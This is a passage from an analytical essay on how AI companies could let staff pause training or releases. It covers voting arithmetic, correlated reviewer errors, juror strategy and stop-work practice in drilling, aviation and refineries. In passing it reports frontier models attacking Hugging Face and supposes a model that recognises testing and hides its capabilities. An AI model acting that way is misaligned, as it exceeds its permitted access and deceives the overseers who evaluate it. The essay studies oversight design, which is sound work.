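| Chief executive and director vote to resume | Resumes | Resumes |

Each of the three members can vote to resume, vote to extend or not vote, which makes 27 combinations. At least two members vote to extend in seven of them, and at least two vote to resume in another seven. The default settles the other 13. Work resumes in 20 of the 27 combinations if the default is to resume and in seven if the default is to extend, though the combinations are not equally likely.

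If work resumes by default, the employee who called the hold can delay the work by three days. The safety officer needs an ally to keep it stopped, and the chief executive can get it restarted simply because the director is too busy to vote. If work stays stopped by default, the same employee can block it until two senior people agree to restart it, so the chief executive needs an ally instead. The hold is then no longer short, although the people who may call it and the people who vote are the same. This default also brings back the stalling that OpenAI's ban on a "filibuster" prevents, because an officer who wants the work stopped benefits if the panel never meets.

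OpenAI leaned towards keeping work paused after its models attacked Hugging Face. It paused research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Many were still paused in mid-August, waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems. Staff gave priority to safety and alignment work. That was a sensible response to a known failure, but a company that expects many false alarms may not want every tester's hold to work this way.

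A company could instead choose the default according to which step the hold is stopping. Training could resume by default, while the publication of a model's weights, which is irreversible, would stay stopped. The company could also extend a hold once, by another three days, if the test the caller asked for has not finished. Otherwise a manager could restart the work by not running the test.

### How a hold can fail

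Repeated holds can add up to a veto. Ten testers taking turns could keep a training run stopped for a month without persuading anyone senior. The company could refuse a second hold on the same grounds unless the caller has new evidence, and require the panel's consent for a third hold on the same model within a month. This is workable because the written note records the earlier grounds. But the third warning may be the correct one, so the board should hear of every hold the panel refuses.

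A panel could also fail in the opposite way, by lifting every hold without much thought. If nine of the first ten holds were unnecessary, its members may barely read the evidence for the eleventh. This can happen without bad intent, as it did when Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some of their monitors' flags. Campos and colleagues propose board oversight of how senior managers handle risk, and an audit function that is free from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. Auditors could re-examine a sample of the lifted holds and report to the board.

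Setting the standard for resuming before anyone knows the result would also help. An Alignment Forum post, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, calls OpenAI's condition for resuming work on a Critical model circular and objects that the company has never published the standard its safeguards must meet. The post accepts that review by the board's Safety and Security Committee is reasonable, but points out that outsiders learn nothing even if the company follows the process perfectly. It recommends that companies publish their criteria before they decide that a model has reached a threshold. In a short hold, the panel could likewise agree at the start which test result would justify resuming.

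A manager who can't lift a hold may still punish the person who called it. Anthropic's rules on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy offer a partial model for protecting callers. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and the company promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Its updated reporting policy, published in March 2026, lets staff ask informally about a possible breach before they report one.

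These protections apply to reports that the company has broken its own policy. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, stresses that Anthropic's reporting policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that other kinds of misconduct fall under policies the company had not published. It is unclear whether the protections would cover a tester who calls a hold because a model looks dangerous even though everyone has followed the rules. OpenAI's framework is slightly broader, because employees can raise concerns about how the company implements it as well as about violations.

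A company could close most of the gap by writing the right to call a hold into its safety framework. Ignoring a hold, or punishing someone for calling one in good faith, would then breach the framework, and the existing channels would apply. The framework should protect callers who turn out to be wrong, since most people can't be sure they are right when they call. It could also require the board committee's consent before the company dismisses anyone who has called a hold in the past year, though that would not prevent subtler penalties, such as a smaller bonus or a move to a duller project. Anonymity is harder to preserve for a hold than for a report, because colleagues notice when a run stops and may guess who stopped it. The safety officer could call the hold in their own name on a tester's behalf, but this would add some delay.

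People also can't stop a problem they don't know about. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal use and training runs it thought riskiest, and did not monitor every job in which a model used tools. Producing alerts takes substantial computing power, because OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much as the activity it monitors. The alerts should go to everyone who might need to call a hold, not only to managers. A right to request test summaries would not replace these alerts, because employees are unlikely to ask about a problem they have no reason to suspect.

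### Which objections remain

Short holds address several objections to letting safety staff stop work. If work resumes by default, an adviser cannot block a release by endlessly asking for tests. Whoever calls a hold has to name a danger, and three identifiable people are accountable for what follows. A single three-day hold also reduces the company's lead over rivals only slightly.

Short holds are less useful when the evidence stays unclear for months. A 72-hour hold would not have settled Anthropic's long uncertainty about its models' biological risks, and a panel would have faced the same choice between proceeding under uncertainty and pausing while rivals continued. Someone would still have to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

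People who want stopping to be easier argue mainly that it lets those closest to a model act on what they know before a manager agrees. A hold might have helped even in June 2026, when OpenAI responders advised against stopping a suspicious test. If the rule had required them to decide only whether the activity deserved a closer look, they might have paused it, though they might equally have seen no reason to.

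Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. The chief executive can't lift a hold alone, but needs only a sympathetic director to restart the work or, under the weaker default, an absent one. A company that adopts short holds still has to decide who can order a long halt, and the disagreement over commercial pressure and careless rivals applies just as strongly to that decision.

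## How many dangerous approvals and needless halts each arrangement produces

Every extra person who can block a release prevents some wrongful approvals and causes some needless halts. The numbers depend on how often reviewers make mistakes and whether they make them about the same models. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the basic arithmetic for organisations that accept or reject projects. An AI model awaiting release is like one of these projects because it is either good or bad and the people who judge it are fallible.

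### All must approve, or any one may

Sah and Stiglitz call an arrangement a hierarchy if a project goes ahead only when every reviewer approves it, and a polyarchy if one approval is enough. If each of *n* reviewers independently approves a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *p*ⁿ and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Joint approval is a hierarchy, and so is a sole halt power if its holder reviews every model. A company is a polyarchy if any one of several executives can approve a release.

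Suppose 5 percent of the models a company considers releasing are too dangerous to release, and each reviewer approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. These rates are illustrative. Real ones would be hard to measure, because a company that holds back a safe model may never find out that it was safe.

With one reviewer, wrongful approvals make up 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.0 percent of all decisions, and needless halts make up 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 percent. If two reviewers must both approve, a dangerous model is approved with probability 0.2² = 0.04 and a safe one with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The table gives the results for these and other rules.

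| Rule | Wrongful approvals (% of decisions) | Needless halts (% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two may approve | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| One reviewer decides | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Both of two must approve | 0.2 | 18.05 |
| All three must approve | 0.04 | 25.7 |
| Any two of three must approve | 0.52 | 2.66 |

### When another veto pays

Moving from one reviewer to two who must both approve prevents wrongful approvals in 0.8 percent of decisions and adds needless halts in 8.55 percent. The second veto is therefore worth having if a wrongful approval is more than about 10.7 times (8.55 ÷ 0.8) as bad as a needless halt. A third veto prevents wrongful approvals in only another 0.16 percent of decisions and adds needless halts in about 7.7 percent, so it is worth having only if a wrongful approval is more than about 48 times as bad. For a fourth veto, the threshold is about 216 times.

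Each of these break-even points is 4.5 times the one before. Each reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a safe model as a dangerous one, so the models that reach the last reviewer are mostly safe, and so are most of the models that reviewer blocks. If a wrongful approval does 99 times as much harm as a needless halt, the company does best with three vetoes. That ratio is probably higher for a decision nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

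Below 10.7, the company would do better to let either of two reviewers approve. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), an earlier version of their work, Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were the more plausible ones. That may well be right for ordinary investments, where a bad project mostly loses its backers' money, but it doesn't apply to a release that could cause a catastrophe.

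The share of models that are dangerous matters as much as the relative harm of the two errors. Sah and Stiglitz proved that an organisation facing a worse set of projects should require more approvals. If 20 percent of the models in the example were dangerous, the second veto would be worthwhile once a dangerous approval was 2.25 times as harmful as a needless halt. If one in a thousand were dangerous, the approval would have to be about 560 times as harmful. A company could reasonably require two signatures for its most capable new model and one for a routine update.

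The last row of the table weakens the case for a two-signature rule. Letting any two of three reviewers approve produces fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer. It also does better than two vetoes at any cost ratio below 48, and above 48, three vetoes do better than two. A company with three equally good and independent reviewers therefore has no reason to choose two vetoes, though two might still be right if a third competent reviewer is hard to find. Sah and Stiglitz stress the cost of adding reviewers, since an organisation that could add independent ones for free could make its decisions almost perfect.

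### When someone does not answer

These calculations assume that reviewers always answer, but real reviewers are sometimes away or busy. Suppose the chief executive and the safety lead each fail to respond to a fifth of decisions, at random, and otherwise judge as before. The four basic arrangements then differ as follows, if we count a safe model left waiting for an answer as a needless halt.

| Arrangement | Wrongful approvals (% of decisions) | Needless halts (% of decisions) |
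|---|---|---|
| Chief executive decides on advice | 0.80 | 26.6 |
| Joint approval | 0.13 | 45.8 |
| Sole halt power for the safety lead | 0.29 | 32.1 |
| Work proceeds by default, chief executive can stop it | 1.80 | 7.6 |

The first row assumes that the advice doesn't change the chief executive's mind. Compared with a sole halt power, joint approval prevents wrongful approvals in 0.16 percent of decisions and adds needless halts in nearly 14 percent. It would be the better choice only if a wrongful approval did more than about 86 times as much harm as a needless halt. But this comparison overstates the harm from joint approval, because a reminder can end a delay caused by silence, while a refusal takes longer to resolve.

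The models that go unreviewed may also not be a random sample. If teams that expect an objection are slow to tell the safety lead about a launch, the unreviewed models will be more dangerous than average, and a sole halt power will let through a larger number of dangerous models than the table shows.

### Ten people who can each stop the work

If a company lets many people halt work on their own authority, any one of them can stop it, so the polyarchy formula applies to halts. Suppose ten people have this power, and each would mistakenly halt 2 percent of safe models and notice 30 percent of real dangers. Together they would stop safe work 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 percent of the time and catch a real danger 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97 percent of the time. One person alone would stop only 2 percent of safe work but miss 70 percent of dangers. A hundred people would stop 87 percent of safe work and catch hardly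 any more dangers than ten.

If 5 percent of models are dangerous, adding the tenth person is worthwhile when a missed danger does more harm than about 26 false stops. Those stops add up to nearly six and a half years of delay if each lasts three months, or about eleven weeks if each is a three-day hold. The number of false alarms is the same either way, but each short hold causes a thirtieth of the delay.

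The saving has a price, since a hold prevents harm only if the people who review it keep the dangerous model stopped. Suppose they extend 80 percent of the holds on dangerous models and 10 percent of those on safe ones. Out of a thousand models, 50 of them dangerous:

| Power held by each of the ten | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped for a long time | Safe models stopped for three days only |
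|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 49 | 174 | 0 |
| Short hold | 39 | 17 | 156 |

Compared with the ten vetoes, the short hold avoids 156 long delays but lets through about ten more dangerous models. On these figures, the ten vetoes would be better if a wrongful approval did more harm than about 16 long delays, as people who fear a catastrophe believe. If it did 99 times as much harm as a long delay, the panel would have to extend about 97 percent of the holds on dangerous models for the short hold to be better.

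### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

All these figures assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent. They often won't be, because the safety lead and the chief executive read the same test report, and both will probably miss anything the tests missed.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds shared mistakes to Sah and Stiglitz's model. Each reviewer's judgement combines a part that everyone shares with a part of their own. The correlation between judgements is 0 if they are independent and approaches 1 as the shared part accounts for more of each judgement. Near 1, a committee of any fixed size behaves like one reviewer whatever its voting rule, so a second veto adds almost nothing.

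Correlation also limits how much adding reviewers to a committee reduces its errors. If each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of them would make no errors without correlation, but would still be wrong about 14 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.6.

In the example of two people who must agree, an intermediate correlation of 0.6 gives about 0.5 percent wrongful approvals instead of 0.2, and 15.3 percent needless halts instead of 18.05. The second veto prevents less harm but also causes fewer delays, because the second reviewer more often repeats both kinds of mistake made by the first. The veto's break-even point rises only slightly, from 10.7 to about 11.5.

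The result changes if reviewers share mistakes mainly about dangerous models. For example, a model might recognise when it is being tested and hide what it can do. Every reviewer who relies on those tests will approve it, though their doubts about safe models may still be fairly independent. In the worst case, a second veto leaves wrongful approvals at 1.0 percent while raising needless halts to 18.05 percent. Li and Hai point out that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good when correlation is higher for bad cases than for good ones. A second reviewer who runs different tests is therefore much more useful than one who rereads the first reviewer's report.

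Li and Hai also measured correlation among AI reviewers, which matters to companies that use AI models as monitors. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, such as checking computer code and verifying facts. Pairs of openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated runs of the same model usually agreed almost perfectly, so a majority of three runs was hardly better than one run. Setting the voting threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is gave about four-fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting, and accounting for correlation gave the rest. The tasks used benchmark questions with known answers, and the votes of human reviewers judging a new model may be more or less correlated than those of the AI reviewers.

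Reviewers can also make each other's judgements worse. People who can see others' decisions tend to put less effort into gathering information of their own, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from one another's choices. The survey also describes work by Khanna and Slezak that supports having employees decide independently, so that whoever combines their views learns more. A company can easily do this by having each reviewer record a judgement before seeing the others'.

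Adding vetoes may also reduce reviewers' effort. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) cites a finding by the economist Nicola Persico that requiring a very large majority is often a mistake, because it weakens members' incentive to inform themselves. In the example, if two reviewers each became less careful because they had a colleague, and approved 45 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent, the pair would let through slightly more of them than one careful reviewer.

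### Jurors who discount their own doubts

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers vote according to their own evidence. They show that strategic reviewers would still do so under certain conditions, but the only alternative they consider is voting against the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, consider voters who may ignore their evidence.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer use the example of a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that, if the vote matters, eleven other people saw grounds for conviction, so the doubts are probably mistaken. If every juror reasons like this, the jury can convict someone whom several of its members privately thought innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that unanimity can lead to high rates of both wrongful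 convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may even be more likely than a smaller one to convict an innocent person.

Joint approval of a release has the same structure, with a dangerous model in place of the innocent defendant. In the running example, if the safety lead's own review goes badly, the chance that the model is dangerous is 30 percent on that evidence alone. If the lead also assumes that the chief executive has independently approved the release, the chance falls to 8.6 percent, and with two other independent approvals it falls to 2 percent. A lead who reasons this way might approve the release despite the bad review.

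But whether the lead *should* sign depends on how much worse a dangerous approval is than a needless halt. An 8.6 percent chance of danger means odds of about 10.7 to 1 that the model is safe, and a 2 percent chance means about 48 to 1. These odds are also the break-even points for the second and third vetoes. If the veto is worth having, a reviewer who expects everyone else to vote honestly should refuse even when the others approve. So the problem Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe arises mainly where the company has more vetoes than the stakes justify, and less where a wrongful approval could be catastrophic.

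Laboratory evidence roughly agrees. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), participants received private clues about which of two states was true and were paid if their group chose correctly. Unanimity worked much better than majority voting when one warning was strong enough to outweigh everyone else's reassuring clues. When both kinds of clue were equally informative, unanimity did badly. The earlier *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that mock juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory's prediction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, reports that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

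The comparison with juries is also imperfect, because Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors vote without talking and their verdict is final. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added either discussion or the possibility of a mistrial, and found that under fairly general conditions honest voting is then stable and unanimity works better than any other rule. A release decision is more like Coughlan's version, because reviewers can talk and a refused model can be resubmitted after more tests. However, Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that he doubts unanimity encourages discussion as well as some have thought.

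Jurors in these models also share a goal and hold separate evidence of equal quality. A chief executive who is under commercial pressure and has read only a summary of the safety lead's results gives the lead little new information by approving, so the lead has little reason to discount their own doubts.

Bouton and colleagues tested a ballot with three options: approve, object or veto. A proposal passes if a majority approves and nobody vetoes, so people can express a mild doubt without blocking it. When clues were equally informative, groups using this ballot made about a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity. When one warning was decisive, the two rules did about equally well. An AI company could use the same ballot with three reviewers. It would have the low error rates of a two-of-three vote for ordinary doubts, and one tester with strong evidence could still stop a release.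 The options would need careful wording, because Bouton and colleagues found that relabelling them changed the results even when the rule stayed the same. If "veto" looks like the normal way to disagree, people may overuse it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Reviewers cause wrongful approvals when they discount their doubts, but they cause needless halts when they trust their own judgement too readily and any of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a group of well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore determines whether the step is taken, so a larger group is more likely to do something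 harmful even if nobody in it is selfish or biased.

In the unilateralist's curse model, if a step's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates, a single person takes it about 16 percent of the time. If four people can each take the step alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. The curse applies to approvals because if any one of several executives can release an AI model, the most optimistic one decides.

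The unilateralist's curse applies to needless halts as well as rash releases. Bostrom and colleagues include cases where each person can "spoil" an initiative, which they describe as formally equivalent with the sign reversed. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. If ten employees can each stop a release, the most pessimistic one decides. If each would wrongly stop 2 percent of safe releases, together they stop 18 percent.

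Dangerous approvals and needless halts differ in how much damage they do. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible steps than for those people can undo. The curse is therefore a strong argument against letting any one executive publish weights, a fairly strong one against giving ten people permanent vetoes, and only a weak one against giving them short holds.

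One remedy is for each person to allow for their position. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), a commentary on the paper, argues that people who can block a project should raise their estimate of its benefits. The doubting juror reasons the same way, but here the reasoning is recommended as a correction. It is sensible when a rule gives too many people a veto, but the jury results suggest that changing the rule can work better. Bostrom and colleagues' calculations for five people also suggest this, since a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

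Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving the decision to one member of the group, which removes the curse and does nearly as well as having everyone adjust their estimates. But their model assumes that everyone is unbiased, and they warn that this arrangement gives no protection against the chosen person's biases. Defenders of leaving both powers with the chief executive could cite the result, but a chief executive who leans towards release would bring that bias to every decision.

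Armstrong doubts that the curse causes much trouble where later checks exist. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on, because later stages will test for those effects. An early training checkpoint may be similar if the company will test the model properly before anyone uses it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

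Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that lone dissenters have often turned out to be right, as many people believe of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that successes may be easier to remember. They also accept that, where other forces already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the amount of such action closer to the right level. This could be true of halts, because stopping a colleague's work is unpleasant and may hurt a career. If reluctance cut each person's chance of acting on a real danger from 30 percent to 5 percent, ten people who could each halt a model would stop a dangerous one only 40 percent of the time.

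## How other industries divide the two powers, and whether staff use them

Reluctance to stop a colleague's work is easier to study outside AI, because staff in some other industries have had the power to halt work for years. US federal rules separate the power to stop work from the power to approve it in research on people, offshore drilling and airline dispatch, and Toyota voluntarily does something similar on its assembly lines. Surveys and accident reports suggest that workers often let a job continue when they think it is unsafe. Ethics committees, which must approve research before it starts, have a reputation for the opposite problem, holding up research that is safe.

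### Who stops and who restarts

A US university or hospital normally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research, before it runs a federally funded study on people. Under *Review by Institution* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the institution's officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. A separate section of the code, also titled *Review by institution*, has almost the same wording for trials that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

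A university president can therefore block research the board has approved but cannot approve research it has rejected. OpenAI's leadership can overturn both approvals and refusals by the Safety Advisory Group. Under the research rule, leadership could still hold back a model the group had cleared, but it could not release one the group had refused or not yet reviewed. The group could then block a release by delaying its review, which OpenAI's ban on a "filibuster" prevents.

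In offshore drilling, far more people have the power to stop work. The Code of Federal Regulations requires operators to let everyone on site halt work, or decline a task, when they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job must ensure it stops in an orderly way, which partly answers Perez's concern about abrupt shutdowns. Work resumes only when the one person with "ultimate work authority" decides that there is no imminent danger. That person must put the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

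This arrangement resembles the short hold, but without a time limit. The most junior person on a rig can stop the drilling, and it stays stopped until the holder of ultimate authority ends the halt, which could be five minutes or a week later. If the holder lifted every halt immediately, the crew would have little more than a right to interrupt.

A captain and a dispatcher must both sign the release for an airline flight. The dispatcher works on the ground, helps the captain plan the flight and monitors its progress. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for dispatch release*, they sign only if they both believe the flight can be made safely. The Code's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) extends this past take-off by requiring the dispatcher to cancel or replan a flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. Anthropic's policy gives its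 Responsible Scaling Officer no such power once a training run has begun.

Requiring two signatures doesn't keep commercial pressure out. *AC 120-101*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts that accident investigators wanted the agency to instruct airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to stay on schedule.

On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who spots a problem can pull the andon cord, which calls a team leader. Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, groups the cord with stop-work cards as symbols of shifting authority down to the people who do the dangerous work. After a pull, the line keeps moving while the leader looks, then stops automatically at the end of that work station unless the leader has cleared the call, so a leader can't keep it running by failing to turn up. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts is similar,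 except that someone has to carry out the pause.

| Case | Who can stop | Who can restart | If nobody decides | Cost of a needless halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on people | The board or the institution's officials, by not approving | Both, by approving the study | The study waits | Often weeks or months, during which patients may go without a useful treatment |
| Offshore drilling | Anyone on site | The holder of ultimate work authority | Work continues until someone stops it, then stays stopped | An idle rig and crew |
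| Airline dispatch | Captain or dispatcher | Both, by agreeing a new plan | The flight waits on the ground but continues in the air | Delayed passengers and extra fuel |
| Toyota's assembly line | Any worker, by calling for a stop | Team leader | After a call, the line stops at the end of the station | Usually minutes of production |

### How often people stop what they see

In 2010 The RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, two-thirds of whom worked in oil and gas services. The employees reported seeing about three unsafe acts a week and intervening in 39 percent of them (Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, 2011, *Study: Employees intervene in only 2 of 5 observed unsafe acts*). About four in five interventions changed the colleague's behaviour at once, so employees immediately stopped roughly a third of the unsafe acts they saw. A quarter said that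 when they kept quiet, it was because the other person would become angry or defensive, and a fifth said it was because speaking up would make no difference.

Respondents were describing their own conduct, probably too favorably. The survey also asked about intervening with a colleague, which is a smaller step than formally halting a job. Even so, a lack of permission explains little of why workers stay silent. NASP's *60% of Safety Risks Go Unreported* cites a finding by the same consultancy that 97 percent of workers feel they have the authority to stop work. Phillip Ragain, who co-wrote the survey, thinks such authority removes only the fear of formal punishment. Experts told the trade magazine Safety+Health that some workers also worry that colleagues will shun them, or that another department will have to speed up to make up for the lost production.

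Employees intervened more often, 62 percent of the time, when they also recorded the unsafe act under their company's observation programme. Filling in a card may prompt people to speak up, but it is equally possible that they only record the cases they have already dealt with.

Having more witnesses may not make up for individual silence. If three people see the same unsafe act and each independently has a 39 percent chance of intervening, at least one will do so 77 percent of the time. But people at a work site watch one another, and each may assume that somebody better placed will act, so their decisions may not be independent.

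On August 6, 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, began to strip the insulation from a leaking pipe while the unit kept running. Company policy gave every individual the authority to stop unsafe work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) describes staff who were uneasy, and some who recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally used the authority before the pipe ruptured and caught fire. One employee gave an opinion and then "walked away", leaving the decision to the head operator. Another stopped arguing because everyone else seemed to agree, explaining, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

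Staff at the same refinery had successfully used their authority when a colleague skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked in unsafe weather. The Board found that it was much harder to use over leaks, vibrations and other process problems, especially when the fix might mean shutting down a unit. A missing harness is a clear breach that takes a few minutes to fix, whereas with a leak, the workers had to challenge a group that included their managers, in an emergency, about a danger that nobody could measure.

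The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers stop-work power a weak safeguard because workers typically use it once a job has begun, when the pressure to finish is greatest and stopping would leave contractors and equipment idle. The Board prefers that companies set shutdown criteria in advance, so that staff only have to decide whether a leak meets them. Chevron adopted a protocol of this kind after the 2012 fire at its Richmond refinery. The Board had drawn a similar lesson from a fatal fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in 1999.

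The Board also urged California to let workers stop unsafe work until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. The state's later rules give ordinary employees less power. Randy Sawyer, a county safety official, described them in the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018). Every refinery employee can refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious physical harm and can recommend shutting down a unit, but the qualified operator in charge has the power to order the shutdown. Some of the uneasy staff at Richmond had already done as much as these rules allow by recommending a shutdown and leaving the decision to someone else.

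### When the rule is clear and people still continue

Airlines have the preset criteria that the Board recommends, but pilots rarely follow them. An approach to a runway is "unstable" if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too far off its path at a set height. Company policy then typically requires a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb away and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that only about 3 percent of those lead to a go-around.

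Pilots already have the power to order a go-around, and it usually takes only minutes, so delay and lack of authority explain little of this, although the manoeuvre does carry some risk. Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013), in *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, asked more than 2,300 pilots to recall either an unstable approach they had continued or a go-around they had flown. Those who continued had perceived far less risk than those who went around, and mainly cited their experience and the crew's ability to compensate. They also admitted to some peer pressure to land. Looking back, they were more likely than the others to think they had taken a needless risk.

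Many pilots also think the limits are too strict. In an experiment with 1,754 of the participants, more than 80 percent saw no need for a go-around at 1,000 feet when the aircraft was 10 knots above its reference speed, even though that exceeds the industry limit. They took deviations from the flight path more seriously. At 500 feet, only about 10 percent would accept exceeding the published limit.

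The airlines had done little to correct this. Pilots who continued an unstable approach told Smith and colleagues that their companies had neither clearly criticized nor clearly supported them, and the Flight Safety Foundation found that managers often didn't know how many of their pilots complied. Everyone in the survey had also survived the landing, and a pilot who breaks the limit ten times without harm has some reason to think it too strict, even if the eleventh landing could end off the runway. AI testers could come to think a capability threshold too strict after several models have crossed it without causing harm.

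### Where stopping is routine

The best evidence that people will stop readily comes from a water utility. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of fieldwork in which one author rode along with six repair crews. Operators who worked alone handed almost half their jobs, in whole or in part, to another crew, and work stopped at least once on more than half the days observed. The crews gave ordinary reasons: a job needed different tools or more people, would outlast the shift, or would cut off customers' water at dinner time.

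Nobody had to justify these decisions. The dispatchers expected some jobs to come back, and operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue without being punished. Formal safety checklists, by contrast, led to only one stop, for a job inside a rail corridor that needed a railway observer. Crews saw no point in stopping over a requirement that the next crew couldn't meet either. They were also less willing to stop when customers had no water or when no replacement crew was free.

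Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew considered leaving, or left, unfinished at the assigned time, so these figures don't show that the crews were unusually careful. Many of these stops had little to do with danger. In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, the host mentions grounding a full aircraft and shutting down a nuclear power station, and Havinga accepts that some stops are hard. But he expects that organisations could make more stops easy by treating a stop as a decision about how best to finish the work.

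In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) reached a compatible conclusion from ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, which was that stopping depended on procedures, equipment and colleagues as well as on an individual's willingness. Havinga and colleagues add that training can make people more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises, but that researchers have not found that the wider crew-training programmes improve safety. Written authority has some value because the workers in Weber's groups could cite it as their reason for stopping, but a company may also blame an employee who had the authority and didn't use it.

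### What a committee's veto costs

Critics of ethics review complain that it is too cautious. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a commentary from May 2026, argues that slow and inconsistent boards keep treatments from patients who will die without them. Tsan replied that there was no evidence that review delayed trials. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, by the same author as the original commentary, cites a large study in which the median time from a trial's kickoff call to approval by a central board was 216 days.

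The boards may not have caused most of that delay, since the period presumably includes the time researchers spent preparing applications. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) timed the two stages separately for a quality improvement study at 14 sites. Researchers took 45 days on average to submit the study, and the boards took 14 days to approve it. The project was simple, and boards probably spend longer on a drug trial. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 trials at five University of California campuses and identified high workload as one influence on approval times.

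The clearest waste occurs when many boards review the same study. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* describes a Canadian project in which every board eventually approved the protocol without changes, but the reviews added delay and expense. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* compares two mostly low-risk Australian studies. Approvals used 38 percent of the budget for a hand hygiene evaluation at 50 hospitals, but 2 percent for a trial at 11 hospitals. Both teams underestimated the time needed by at least six months.

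The Canadian boards' approvals don't prove that review was useless, because researchers who know a board will read their protocol may design a safer study. But the first review should provide most of that benefit, as Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic implies.

One remedy is to let a single board decide for every site. In a children's medical device trial described in *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, the shared board took 11 months to give its first approval, but approvals at later hospitals took one month on average. More broadly, however, *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports that many of the policy's expected benefits had yet to appear, and that many researchers and administrators felt it had shifted or even increased their burden.

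All this research measures delay. Deciding whether the boards' veto is worth the delay would also require an estimate of how many harmful studies the boards prevent, which is much harder to obtain.

### What AI companies could copy

The easiest rule for AI companies to copy comes from the offshore industry, where operators must make clear who holds ultimate work authority at all times, including when it passes to someone else and when several facilities work together. An AI company could do the same for each large training run at almost no cost. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", which would not meet that standard if staff were told nothing more specific.

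The offshore test, which lets workers stop a job only when death or serious harm is imminent, would work badly in AI development. A drilling crew can often see or smell an imminent danger, but an AI tester may have only a strange evaluation result and a theory about what it means, so the tester could almost never use the power. Research ethics is a closer model for release decisions, because boards judge a danger on paper before anyone is exposed to it.

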